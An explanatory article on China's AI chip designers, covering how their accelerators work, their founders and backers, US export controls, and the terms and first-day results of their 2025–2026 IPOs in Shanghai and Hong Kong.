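# Chinese AI chipmakers on the stock market and China's drive for chip self-sufficiency

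## What is an AI chip, and which Chinese companies design them?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia dominates the world market. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and the Chinese government has pushed for domestic substitutes. Five Chinese designers of AI chips went public in Shanghai or Hong Kong between December 2025 and September 2026: Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame. In China they compete with Cambricon and Hygon, which listed earlier, and with the chip arms of Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu.

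### Training and inference

A neural network is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and using it means repeatedly multiplying them by an input. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another's results, so a chip can do thousands at once. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is poor at this. KrASIA's *Iluvatar CoreX becomes first Chinese GPGPU firm to gain HKEX listing approval* describes the usual division of labour, in which the CPU handles decision logic, manages memory and coordinates tasks, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) applies the same operation to large amounts of data in parallel. A GPU still needs a CPU to manage it, as TechTarget points out, so an accelerator such as a GPU is always an addition to a computer.

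Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software measures the error and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on ten trillion tokens needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which take thousands of linked chips weeks to complete.

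Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 200 billion per token for the same model. That is far less than training requires, but the work is repeated for every user and every word. The chip must also fetch the parameters from memory each time. At two bytes each, they take up 200 gigabytes. Servers spread this burden by handling many users together, but inference speed is still often limited by memory rather than arithmetic.

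GPUs can handle both training and inference, as Google Cloud's *What is a GPU and its role in AI?* explains, but a designer can tune a chip for one of them. Iluvatar CoreX's *Annual Report 2025* describes two product lines, the TG series for training in large clusters and the ZK series for inference. The ZK chips have extra circuits for whole-number arithmetic, which can be enough for inference. Training is the harder market to enter, because one faulty chip or slow link can hold up the whole cluster. In June 2026, Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* reported that a growing number of Chinese AI labs were experimenting with moving the earlier phases of training onto domestic chips, which suggests that much of this work still ran on foreign ones.

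### General-purpose GPUs and specialised chips

GPUs began as chips for drawing images, and IBM's *What is AI hardware?* notes that the parallel processing they use for rendering also suits AI. A general-purpose GPU, or GPGPU, has many small programmable cores, so a researcher who invents a new kind of model can write code for it straight away, and the same card can run a weather simulation. Designers of specialised chips give up some of this flexibility by fixing more of the circuitry in advance for the operations that neural networks use most, above all matrix multiplication. They use the space and power this saves to do more of it. Google's TPU is the best-known example. The industry calls such chips application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) or domain-specific architectures (DSAs).

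Securities Times' *国产AI芯片四小龙齐聚资本市场 行业进入系统性竞争新阶段* (2026) groups Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren with Nvidia as designers of GPUs, and Enflame, Cambricon and Huawei, with its Ascend chips, with Google as designers of specialised chips. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that specialised chips deliver markedly more computing for their size and power use, which suits large-scale inference. The drawbacks he listed are mostly about software: every maker has its own tools, those tools support some operations better than others, and moving a model to these chips takes more skilled engineers.

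Enflame's chairperson, Zhao Lidong, argues that inference depends less and less on Nvidia's software, so buyers now choose chips on value for money. Enflame sells AI chips, so Zhao has an interest in making this argument, but Goldman Sachs also expects a shift in this direction. It forecasts that chips other than general-purpose GPUs will grow from 36% of the AI chips shipped in AI servers in 2024 to 45% in 2027.

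The distinction between GPUs and specialized AI chips is blurry in practice. Nvidia's GPUs contain blocks that only multiply matrices, and journalists tend to call all AI chips GPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) uses the term for Huawei's Ascend. *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies as Enflame Technology lists* (Chi, 2026) uses it for Enflame, whose chairperson describes the company's architecture as domain-specific.

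### From design to data centre

Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads and MetaX are all fabless, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Fabless companies, which also include Nvidia, design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. Most of their employees are engineers. At the end of 2025, 689 of Biren Technology's 842 employees worked in research and development, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

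To design a chip such as MetaX's C600, which is used for training and inference, engineers first decide what its cores will do and which instructions they will execute. They then use design software to turn that plan into a layout of billions of transistors. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence lead the market for this software, and Empyrean is the best-known Chinese supplier. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as IP cores, so they don't have to draw every part themselves. The work ends with the tape-out, when the designer sends the finished layout to a factory. A mistake found after that can delay the chip by months.

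A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, building up the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's leading chips, and SMIC is the most advanced foundry in mainland China. Caixin's *China’s AI Chip Leaders Ride IPO Wave Amid Drive for Tech Self-Sufficiency* (2025) reports that US sanctions in November 2024 halted production orders for MetaX's C500 chip at its original foundry. MetaX has designed its successor, the C600, for a domestic supply chain.

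A processor this fast needs memory that can supply data quickly enough to keep it busy. The C600 uses HBM3e, a generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply. CXMT is China's leading maker of DRAM, the kind of memory used in these stacks.

A packaging company mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, then seals and tests the result. TSMC does much of this work for Nvidia. JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics are among the largest packaging companies in China. Yicai reported in late November 2026 that Biren now buys both manufacturing and packaging from domestic suppliers.

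The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board with its power supply and connectors, forming an accelerator card. Server makers such as Inspur in China, or Dell and Supermicro in the United States, fit several cards into one machine along with CPUs. A data centre then links many machines into a cluster. Biren Technology describes a cluster at a national computing centre that links 2,048 cards with optical connections.

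Customers cannot use an AI chip without a software stack, which consists of the compilers, libraries and tools that let programs run on the chip. Nvidia has been building its stack, CUDA, for nearly two decades. Most AI developers write in a framework such as PyTorch and rarely touch CUDA directly, but the framework relies on CUDA libraries, and other chipmakers have to supply an equivalent for each one.

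Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren have made their software stacks compatible with CUDA so that customers can move existing code at lower cost. Moore Threads calls its version MUSA, and Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reports that it supports more than 800,000 developers. The figure does not measure how much those developers use it. Enflame instead built a platform, TopsRider, that does not run CUDA code.

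### The companies and their owners

The Chinese press calls Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame the "four little dragons". The group does not include Iluvatar CoreX, which is older than all four.

| Company | Founded | Where the founders came from | Type of chip | Main backers or owner | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 2020 | Nvidia | GPU | Founder Zhang Jianzhong; private investors | Shanghai, 2025 |
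| MetaX | 2020 | AMD | GPU | HongShan, Matrix Partners China | Shanghai, 2025 |
| Biren | 2019 | SenseTime | GPU | Founder and staff; funds linked to Cinda and Country Garden | Hong Kong, 2026 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 2015 | Oracle | GPU | Centurium Capital, staff, HongShan | Hong Kong, 2026 |
| Enflame | 2018 | AMD | Specialised | Tencent | Shanghai, 2026 |
| Cambricon | 2016 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Specialised | Founder Chen Tianshi; the academy | Shanghai, 2020 |
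| Hygon | 2014 | Sugon, a supercomputer maker | CPU and GPU | Sugon | Shanghai, 2022 |
| Huawei Ascend | 2018 (first chips) | Huawei's own staff | Specialised | Huawei, which its employees own | No |
| T-Head | 2018 | Alibaba's own staff | Parallel processor ("PPU") | Alibaba | Alibaba has filed |
| Kunlunxin | 2021 (as a separate company) | Baidu's own staff | Specialised | Baidu | Baidu has filed |

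Much of the know-how in the younger companies came from two American firms, one of them Nvidia. Zhang Jianzhong joined Nvidia in 2006, ran its Greater China business, and left a month before Moore Threads began work in September 2020, according to Zhang (2025), a reporter for TMTPost. Other senior people at Moore Threads also came from Nvidia's Chinese arm. The company first made graphics chips for games and later turned to AI accelerators, according to Dina (2026) in *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%*. That may be why it still sells what it calls a "full-function" GPU, which draws images as well as running AI models.

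MetaX's three founders worked at AMD in Shanghai. Huajin Securities' *沐曦股份（688802.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (2025) lists Chen Weiliang as a former senior director there, and Peng Li and Yang Jian as former fellows, AMD's title for its most senior engineers.

Unlike the other founders, Biren's Zhang Wen is a Harvard-trained lawyer. He was president of SenseTime, a Chinese AI software company, before starting Biren in September 2019. The chip expertise came from the people he hired. His chief technology officer, Zhou Hong, had been an architect at Nvidia and later at Huawei's American research centre. The chief operating officer, Linglan Zhang, had spent 14 years at AMD and then worked at Hygon's research centre in Austin, Texas.

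Iluvatar CoreX has changed more than the others since it began. According to Caproasia's *Shanghai Iluvatar CoreX Semiconductor*, Li Yunpeng, formerly of Oracle, started it in December 2015 with engineers from AMD, Nvidia, Oracle and Fujitsu. Gai Lujiang, an accountant and investment manager, now runs it, and the head of chip development came from AMD. There are so few experienced people that rivals hire from each other. One Iluvatar vice-president left in 2021, joined Biren for a year and then came back.

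Two brothers, Chen Tianshi and Chen Yunji, founded Cambricon in 2016 out of research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It has no roots in either American company, a contrast that TrendForce also draws. Hygon started with CPUs based on designs licensed from AMD and later added accelerators. *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026) lists Hygon and Moore Threads among the companies competing to fill the gap left by the export controls.

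Ownership of the start-ups is scattered. Zhang Jianzhong directly holds 11.06% of Moore Threads, according to Chen, writing for the Taiwanese news site Anue. Peixian Qianyao, an investment vehicle that invested just 1.9 million yuan early on, held 4.25% before the listing. At Biren, Zhang Wen and a partnership that holds shares for employees vote as a bloc of about 15%. A fund majority-owned by Cinda, a state asset manager, has 3.3%, and the property developer Country Garden has 2.7%.

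The owner of the private equity firm Centurium has an interest in 24% of Iluvatar CoreX's shares, and staff partnerships controlled by Gai hold 21%, with some shares counted in both figures. Public bodies in Beijing, Shanghai, Qingdao and Sichuan each own around 2% or less. The Information reported that the venture capital firm HongShan, formerly Sequoia China, invested in Iluvatar. HongShan has also invested in MetaX, whose *2026年半年度报告* (2026) names HongShan's funds alongside those of Matrix Partners China.

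Unlike the other start-ups, Enflame relies on one large company. Tencent, the internet group behind WeChat, is its main customer and also backs it (Peddie, 2026, *Enflame completes China’s four-dragons IPOs*). Enflame therefore partly resembles T-Head and Kunlunxin, which developed inside the companies that use their chips.

### The Entity List and the stock market

US export controls require a licence to supply certain chips, tools or services to certain countries or companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It also keeps the Entity List of organisations that may receive US-controlled technology only under licence. BIS added Biren to the list in October 2023 (Pandaily, *Biren Technology Secures CSRC Filing for Hong Kong IPO*), and Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026) calls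 this a major setback. Such a listing affects a fabless company mainly through its suppliers. Foundries outside the United States also depend on American equipment and software, so US rules can apply even to wafers that never leave Asia.

An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, raises money the company doesn't have to repay. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward* (2025) cites an analyst who says this is the main attraction for chip designers, because their research is so expensive. Listing can also remove old obligations. Some of Biren's early investors could make the company buy back their shares, which accountants treat as a debt. The listing ended that right and turned the debt into ordinary equity. In return, the company must publish audited accounts and answer to outsiders. Three independent directors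 joined Biren's board the day it listed, and the company has to explain why Zhang Wen is both chairman and chief executive, which Hong Kong's governance code discourages. Investors also take on risk. The cover of Moore Threads' prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), carries the standard warning for Shanghai's STAR Market, the exchange's board for technology companies, about heavy research spending, unstable results and a high risk of delisting. A lock-up bars existing owners from selling for a set period after the listing. For Biren's founder and main early investors, Chinese company law sets it at a year, until 2 January 2027.

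## Which companies listed, when and on what terms?

The five companies went public over nine months and raised about $3.8 billion in total. Moore Threads began trading in Shanghai on 5 December 2025, and MetaX followed on 17 December. Biren listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026 and Iluvatar CoreX on 8 January. Enflame listed in Shanghai on 11 September 2026. Only the two Hong Kong listings took place in January 2026, though news reports often describe the listings as a wave that month.

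Cambricon set a precedent for other Chinese AI chipmakers when it joined the STAR Market on 20 July 2020 while still making losses. It raised 2.58 billion yuan by selling 40.1 million shares at 64.39 yuan each, and the shares closed their first day 230% above that price. Its first full year of profit came in 2025, according to Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026).

| | Moore Threads | MetaX | Biren | Iluvatar CoreX | Enflame |
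|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 5 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 2 January 2026 | 8 January 2026 | 11 September 2026 |
| Exchange | Shanghai | Shanghai | Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Shanghai |
| Offer price | 114.28 yuan | 104.66 yuan | HK$19.60 | HK$144.60 | 142.18 yuan |
| Shares sold | 70 million | 40.1 million | About 285 million | 25.4 million | 43 million |
| Sum raised | 8.00 billion yuan | 4.20 billion yuan | HK$5.58 billion | HK$3.68 billion | 6.12 billion yuan |
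| Retail orders per share available | About 2,750 | About 2,990 | About 2,350 | About 410 | 4,073 |
| Main investors with reserved shares | China Insurance Investment Fund, staff, Beijing Electronics Holding | National AI fund, staff | 23 cornerstone investors, including Qiming Venture Partners | 18 cornerstone investors | Tencent, ZTE, Tongfu Microelectronics, Hua Hong Grace |
| First-day close | 600.50 yuan (+425%) | About 830 yuan (nearly +700%) | About HK$34.50 (+76%) | HK$156.80 (+8%) | 397 yuan (+179%) |
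| Stated use of the money | Three new chips; working capital | General-purpose and inference GPUs | Mostly research and development | Mostly research and development | Fifth- and sixth-generation AI chips; joint hardware and software projects |

The retail figures for Shanghai and Hong Kong aren't strictly comparable. Shanghai's are based on the shares available after a late transfer from institutions to the public, while Hong Kong's are based on the shares first set aside for the public.

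### How Moore Threads divided its shares

A large Shanghai IPO has three groups of buyers. Strategic investors agree in advance to buy a reserved block of shares at the final price and hold it for at least a year. Fund managers and other institutions bid in the "offline" part, and their bids guide the price. The public applies online after the price is fixed.

Moore Threads offered 70 million new shares, equal to 14.89% of its total shares after the offering, and existing shareholders sold none of theirs. At 114.28 yuan a share, the company was worth 53.7 billion yuan, about 122 times its 2024 revenue. It was the first IPO of 2025 priced above 100 yuan a share, according to Wallstreetcn's *4.82 million investors rushed to buy Moore Threads, who got the shares?* (2025).

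Moore Threads sold 14 million shares, a fifth of its offer, to ten strategic investors. The largest buyer, the China Insurance Investment Fund, spent 500 million yuan. A fund for 186 of Moore Threads' senior managers and key employees spent 333 million, and an investment arm of the state-owned Beijing Electronics Holding spent 300 million. China Telecom's investment company and the food-delivery group Meituan bought smaller amounts. Most of the other outside investors belong to central or local government, including city funds from Wuxi and Hefei.

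In the offline part of the offering, 267 institutions applied for 70.4 billion shares and received 39.2 million. They could choose among three levels of lock-up. The strictest required them to hold 70% of their allotment for nine months, and nearly all the locked-up offline shares were in that category.

Moore Threads initially set aside 11.2 million shares for the public, who applied for about 4,126 times that number. The offer's rules required a transfer if the multiple exceeded 100, so the company and its lead underwriter, CITIC Securities, moved 5.6 million shares from institutions to the public. This raised the public portion to 16.8 million shares and lowered the multiple to about 2,750. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Challenger Moore Threads Jumps 425% in China Debut* (2025) gives the lower figure, but the higher one also circulates and is correct for the offer before the transfer.

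The public nominally ordered about 5.3 trillion yuan of shares. Applicants must already own Shanghai-listed shares, which limits how much they can order, but they pay only if they win an allotment in a ballot. Because ordering the maximum costs nothing, the oversubscription multiple shows how many people expected the price to rise but is a poor measure of how much they were ready to invest.

Moore Threads' share ballot had 33,600 winning lots of 500 shares for 4.83 million accounts, according to *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025), so at most one account in 144 won. A few winners then failed to pay, and CITIC Securities had to buy their 29,302 shares for 3.35 million yuan. Those shares were worth 17.6 million yuan at the end of the first day of trading.

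Moore Threads received the money from its share sale on 28 November, a week before trading began. It kept 7.58 billion yuan after 424 million yuan in costs (Moore Threads, 2026). The company plans to use the money to develop three products: an AI chip for both training and inference, a graphics chip, and an AI "system on a chip", which combines several kinds of processor on one chip. The rest will be working capital. The company warned investors that these projects would add to its losses during development.

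### Who gained from the first-day rise?

Moore Threads shares opened at 650 yuan on 5 December, touched 688 and closed at 600.50, according to KrASIA's *Moore Threads makes record IPO debut*. The close was 486.22 yuan above the offer price. Multiplied by 70 million shares, that gap comes to 34.0 billion yuan, or 4.25 times the 8.0 billion the company had raised. (The ratio always equals the percentage rise, so it is easy to work out for any IPO.)

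None of the 34 billion went to Moore Threads. The company had sold its shares at 114.28 yuan and had no more to sell that day. The gain belonged to the people and institutions that bought in the IPO:

| Buyers in the IPO | Shares | Paid | Gain at the first close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic investors | 14.0 million | 1.60 billion yuan | 6.8 billion yuan |
| Institutions (offline) | 39.2 million | 4.48 billion yuan | 19.1 billion yuan |
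| The public (online) | 16.8 million | 1.92 billion yuan | 8.2 billion yuan |
| Total | 70.0 million | 8.00 billion yuan | 34.0 billion yuan |

A member of the public who won one lot paid 57,140 yuan and was 243,110 yuan ahead by the close. Institutions made more than half of the total gain, although lock-ups stopped them from selling most of their shares. According to Moore Threads' listing announcement, only 29.4 million shares could be traded on the first day. Holders of those shares could therefore have taken about 14.3 billion yuan of the gain in cash by selling at the closing price, while the other 19.7 billion was a paper gain. The cash came from investors who were buying in the market for the first time.

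The institutions' paper gains have since shrunk, but they still stood at 264% when the main offline lock-up ended on 7 September 2026 and the shares closed at 415.48 yuan, according to Yicai's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s First Share Unlock* (2026). Most of the strategic investors can't sell until 7 December.

CITIC Securities, the lead underwriter, helped the company set the price. Exchange rules also required a CITIC subsidiary to buy 2% of the offer and hold it for two years, which is meant to discourage underwriters from overcharging investors. By the close of the first trading day, the subsidiary's 1.4 million shares had gained 681 million yuan. CITIC and three junior underwriters shared 392 million yuan in fees.

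The low IPO price diluted Moore Threads' existing shareholders more than a higher price would have. At 600.50 yuan a share, the company could have raised the same 8.0 billion yuan by selling 13.3 million shares, and those shareholders would have kept 96.8% of the company instead of 85.1%. Some of them recovered a little through the staff fund, in which the founder, Zhang Jianzhong, had invested 30 million yuan.

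The 34 billion yuan is best read as an upper estimate of what Moore Threads gave up, because the company might not have been able to charge 600.50 yuan a share. Trading in 6.25% of its shares produced that price, and putting 70 million shares on sale at once would have pushed it down. STAR Market rules also let a new share move without limit for its first five trading days, after which it can rise or fall by at most 20% a day.

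Bloomberg Law called the 425% gain the largest first-day rise for any Chinese IPO above $1 billion since the reforms of 2019, more than double the foundry SMIC's 202% rise in 2020. The memory maker CXMT broke that record less than eight months later, when its shares rose 466% on their first day of trading, 27 July 2026 (Chan, 2026, *A Chinese chip maker’s shares surged 466% in their first day*).

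### MetaX

MetaX rose even more than Moore Threads, though its offering was too small to qualify for that record. It sold 40.1 million new shares, or 10.02% of the company, at 104.66 yuan each. The sale raised 4.20 billion yuan, or about 3.90 billion after costs.

The public applied for MetaX shares on 5 December, the day Moore Threads began trading. MetaX had already fixed its price, so it could not charge more when Moore Threads' shares quintupled. Online applicants received 0.0335% of what they ordered, slightly less than the 0.0364% at Moore Threads, according to Huanqiu's *沐曦股份上市在即,能否复刻摩尔线程“肉签”神话?* (2025). In the offline offering, 269 institutions ordered 57.2 billion shares. The strategic investors included the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund. Managers and staff took 821,555 shares and a subsidiary of the underwriter took 955,474, according to a summary on Webull.

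MetaX's shares rose by nearly 700% on 17 December, according to *How Chinese Chipmakers Are Igniting a New IPO Supercycle* (Liimatainen, 2025). By the same calculation as before, buyers in the 4.2 billion yuan IPO gained nearly 29 billion yuan. Again, few shares were available to trade, with owners free to sell just 18.1 million of the company's 400.1 million shares, or 4.5%.

These rises look less exceptional beside other mainland listings. In 2025, new shares there gained 250% on average on their first day, according to Global Finance, which attributes this partly to the authorities' limits on the number of IPOs. The limits were meant to stop new shares from drawing money away from the rest of the market, and they left investors with few new listings to buy. Enthusiasm for AI chips may explain why Moore Threads and MetaX beat the average, but a large part of their first-day gains was typical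 of Shanghai IPOs that year.

### Biren and Iluvatar CoreX in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong debuts were much calmer than those in Shanghai. Biren sold about 285 million shares at HK$19.60 and raised HK$5.58 billion, or $717 million. (Peddie gives $897 million, which is too high for that many shares at that price.) Retail investors applied for about 2,350 times the shares first set aside for the public, a level of demand comparable to Shanghai's.

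Cornerstone investors in Hong Kong, much like strategic investors in Shanghai, commit to buy shares before the sale opens and accept a lock-up. Biren had 23 of them, and they took about half of the offer.

Biren's shares opened at HK$35.70 on 2 January and reached HK$42.88, according to LexisNexis' *China AI chipmaker Biren soars over 100% on Hong Kong debut* (2026). They closed almost 76% above the offer price. Fortune reported that this was the best first day for a Hong Kong listing of $700 million or more since the video company Kuaishou gained 161% in early 2021. Kenny Ng, a strategist at China Everbright Securities International, attributed the demand partly to scarcity, because Biren was the first GPU-focused company to list in the city.

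Iluvatar CoreX listed six days later without that advantage. It sold 25.4 million shares at HK$144.60. They opened at HK$190.20 but closed at HK$156.80, only 8% above the offer price. The IPO raised HK$3.68 billion, and its buyers gained about HK$310 million on the first day. Of the five companies, Iluvatar CoreX set its offer price closest to what the market would pay.

Moore Threads and Biren make the same kind of product, were founded within a year of each other and listed four weeks apart. Moore Threads rose 425% on the mainland, and Biren rose 76% in Hong Kong. The difference probably has more to do with the two stock markets than with the chips. Hong Kong didn't ration new listings as the mainland did, and investors there, many of them international institutions, can choose among chip companies all over the world.

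### Enflame

Enflame listed eight months after Iluvatar CoreX, when investors could already buy shares in four similar companies. It sold 43 million new shares, about 10% of the company, at 142.18 yuan each. The price valued Enflame at 61.2 billion yuan, or about 62 times its 2025 revenue, according to Caixin's *Tencent-Backed AI Chipmaker Enflame Eyes $9 Billion Valuation in IPO* (2026). That multiple was about half of Moore Threads' at its IPO.

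Tencent, which already owned about a fifth of Enflame, bought another 1.75 million shares for 248 million yuan. The other strategic investors included state pension funds, companies linked to the phone maker Xiaomi, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. The chip packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics and the chip foundry Hua Hong Grace also invested. Chip designers want good relations with suppliers when factory capacity is short, though a small shareholding doesn't oblige a supplier to reserve any.

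Press reports again gave two figures for retail demand. The Standard's *Tencent-backed Enflame IPO draws 6,109 times online demand* (2026) reported that online investors ordered 6,109 times the shares first available to them. Enflame then moved 3.4 million shares to the online offering, which cut the multiple to 4,073. *Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame nearly triples in its Shanghai debut* (Dina, 2026) reports that about 7 million investors ordered 42.1 billion shares and received 0.025% of that number.

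By this count, the public wanted Enflame's shares more than those of Moore Threads or MetaX, yet their first-day rise was the smallest of the three Shanghai listings. The shares opened at 410 yuan, climbed to 475 and closed at 397, a gain of 179%. That left IPO buyers about 11 billion yuan ahead, or 1.8 times the sum raised. The small number of tradable shares can't explain the difference, since Enflame had even fewer than its rivals, with only 4.16% of the company available on the first day, according to The Standard's *Tencent-backed Enflame to debut in Shanghai on Friday*. The market was weak that day (the STAR 50, an index of large companies on the board, fell 1%), and AI chip shares were no longer so scarce that investors had to pay extra for them.

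Enflame raised slightly more than the 6 billion yuan it had planned. It will spend most of the money on developing its fifth and sixth generations of AI chips and bringing them to production, according to Yicai's *Enflame's Stock Almost Triples in Value as Tencent-Backed Chipmaker Debuts in Shanghai* (2026). The rest will pay for projects that develop hardware and software together.

### Second listings in Hong Kong

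Moore Threads' board approved a plan on 7 August 2026, eight months after the company's stock market debut, to issue H shares and apply to list on the main board of the Hong Kong exchange. H shares are shares in a mainland Chinese company that trade in Hong Kong. The company announced the plan two days after the board's approval.

Moore Threads said it planned to list in Hong Kong to deepen its international strategy, attract research and management staff, and improve its governance and competitiveness, according to Zhitong Finance's *Moore Thread (688795.SH) plans to go public in Hong Kong* (2026). Companies give similar reasons for almost any second listing. Caixin's *Moore Threads Plans Hong Kong Listing to Fuel AI Chip Push* (2026) instead emphasizes the heavy capital needs of chip designers competing for supplies.

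The company's accounts partly support Caixin's explanation. Moore Threads spent 769 million yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *China GPU maker Moore Threads plans Hong Kong listing* (2026). At that rate, the 7.58 billion yuan from its Shanghai listing would last almost five years, so research alone hardly explains the need for more. But chip designers often have to pay in advance to secure supplies, and Moore Threads' prepayments, mostly for materials, grew from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 1.13 billion by mid-2025.

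The timing was also good for selling shares. Dina noted that first-time share sales in Hong Kong had already raised more than $42 billion in 2026, the most in six years. Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical links for data centres, had raised $6.8 billion there in July.

MetaX had announced a similar plan to list in Hong Kong in June, half a year after its Shanghai debut. It intends to spend the money on new GPUs, its MXMACA software, acquisitions and marketing, among other things, according to Huanqiu's *国产GPU沐曦股份上市半年后筹划赴港上市* (2026). Its shareholders have approved the plan and given the company 24 months to carry it out.

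Moore Threads was at an earlier stage when it last reported on its Hong Kong listing plan, in August. Its shareholders still had to vote on the plan, according to Internet Info Agency's *Moore Threads Plans H-Share IPO in Hong Kong* (2026). The company had not set a size or date for the sale, and said only that it would list at an "appropriate time".

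## How could loss-making companies list so quickly?

Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame were all losing money when they listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, whose rules have allowed loss-making companies to list since it opened in 2019. Cambricon listed there in 2020, also while losing money. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national regulator, stopped approving such listings in 2023 and resumed in June 2025.

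### The STAR Market's listing standards

A company can qualify for the STAR Market under any one of five standards:

| Standard | Minimum expected market value | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Two profitable years with 50 million yuan of profit in total, or one profitable year with revenue of 100 million |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Annual revenue of 200 million yuan; research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
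| Third | 2 billion yuan | Annual revenue of 300 million yuan; operating cash flow of 100 million over three years |
| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Annual revenue of 300 million yuan |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | A large potential market, state approval of the main product or business, and some results already achieved |

Only the first standard requires a profit. Moore Threads had revenue of about 440 million yuan in 2024, enough to meet the fourth standard, and MetaX and Enflame had more.

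Most coverage of the 2025 reforms focuses on the fifth standard, which Caixin Global's *China Reopens the Door for Loss-Making Tech Startups to Go Public* (2025) calls "long-dormant". It requires no revenue and had mainly suited drug developers, who may sell nothing for years. Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026) reports that Wu Qing, the CSRC's chairman, said on 17 June 2026 that the regulator would extend the standard to AI companies. By then Moore Threads and MetaX had been trading for six months, and Enflame had passed its exchange review on 15 June.

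The real obstacle was the pause in approvals. The CSRC slowed all IPOs in August 2023 to support falling share prices. According to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Restarting IPOs for Unprofitable Companies* (2025), the last loss-making company to list before the pause was Centec Communications, which designs chips for network switches, on 14 September 2023. In March 2024 the CSRC's Communist Party committee spoke of "prudently restoring" the fifth standard. Enflame and Biren registered in August and September 2024 for "coaching", the compulsory preparation that an underwriter gives a company before a mainland IPO. Both were therefore preparing nearly a year before the market reopened, though Biren later chose Hong Kong.

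### The reforms of June 2025

Wu announced the reopening on 18 June 2025 at the Lujiazui Forum, an annual finance conference in Shanghai. The CSRC created a "sci-tech growth tier" within the STAR Market and put all the market's unprofitable companies in it, new and existing (Science and Technology Daily, 2025). The tier serves as a warning to investors and doesn't change the listing standards. Individuals must sign a risk statement before they buy shares in its new members. They must also meet the STAR Market's usual requirements of 500,000 yuan in their accounts and two years of trading experience.

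A new member leaves the tier after two profitable years with combined profit above 50 million yuan, according to China Daily's *STAR Market reforms good for tech gains* (2025), or after one profitable year with revenue of at least 100 million yuan. China Daily describes the 100 million as profit, but the rule refers to revenue. Companies that were already on the board leave as soon as they make a profit.

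The CSRC also introduced pre-review, which lets a company ask the exchange to examine a draft filing in private if early publicity would harm it, for instance because the filing describes sensitive technology. The company publishes the documents only when it formally applies. The memory maker CXMT was the first company to apply after a pre-review. Its official review time leaves out the pre-review, because the count starts at the formal application.

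Another pilot lets the exchange treat backing from an experienced institutional investor as evidence of a company's quality. The investor must have held at least 3% of the company, or invested 500 million yuan in it, for two years before the application. Shanghai Municipal Government's *STAR Market to introduce new growth tier* (2025) specifies that the pilot covers only applicants under the fifth standard.

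Neither measure can explain how quickly Moore Threads was approved, because the exchange accepted its application on 30 June, before the detailed guidelines on pre-review and experienced investors came out on 13 July, according to Caixin Global's *Mainland China Resumes IPOs for Unprofitable Companies Posing New Challenges for Regulators* (2025). Moore Threads benefited mainly from the regulator's renewed willingness to approve loss-making companies.

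### Moore Threads' path to approval

Moore Threads registered for coaching in November 2024, with CITIC Securities as its adviser. After the Shanghai exchange accepted its application, the exchange's reviewers sent written questions about the business and its accounts, and the company published its answers. The exchange's listing committee approved the application on 26 September 2025, 88 days after the exchange accepted it.

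The file then went to the CSRC, which has the final say. Under the registration system, which China introduced with the STAR Market, the exchange mainly judges whether a company meets the standards and discloses enough, and the CSRC checks the exchange's work. The CSRC registered the Moore Threads IPO on 30 October. The public applied for shares on 24 November, eleven days before trading began.

| | Cambricon | Moore Threads | MetaX | Enflame |
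|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange accepts application | 26 March 2020 | 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Listing committee approves | 2 June 2020 | 26 September 2025 | 24 October 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
| CSRC registers the IPO | 23 June 2020 | 30 October 2025 | Mid-November 2025 | By 10 July 2026 |
| Trading begins | 20 July 2020 | 5 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 11 September 2026 |
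| Days from acceptance to trading | 116 | 158 | 170 | 232 |

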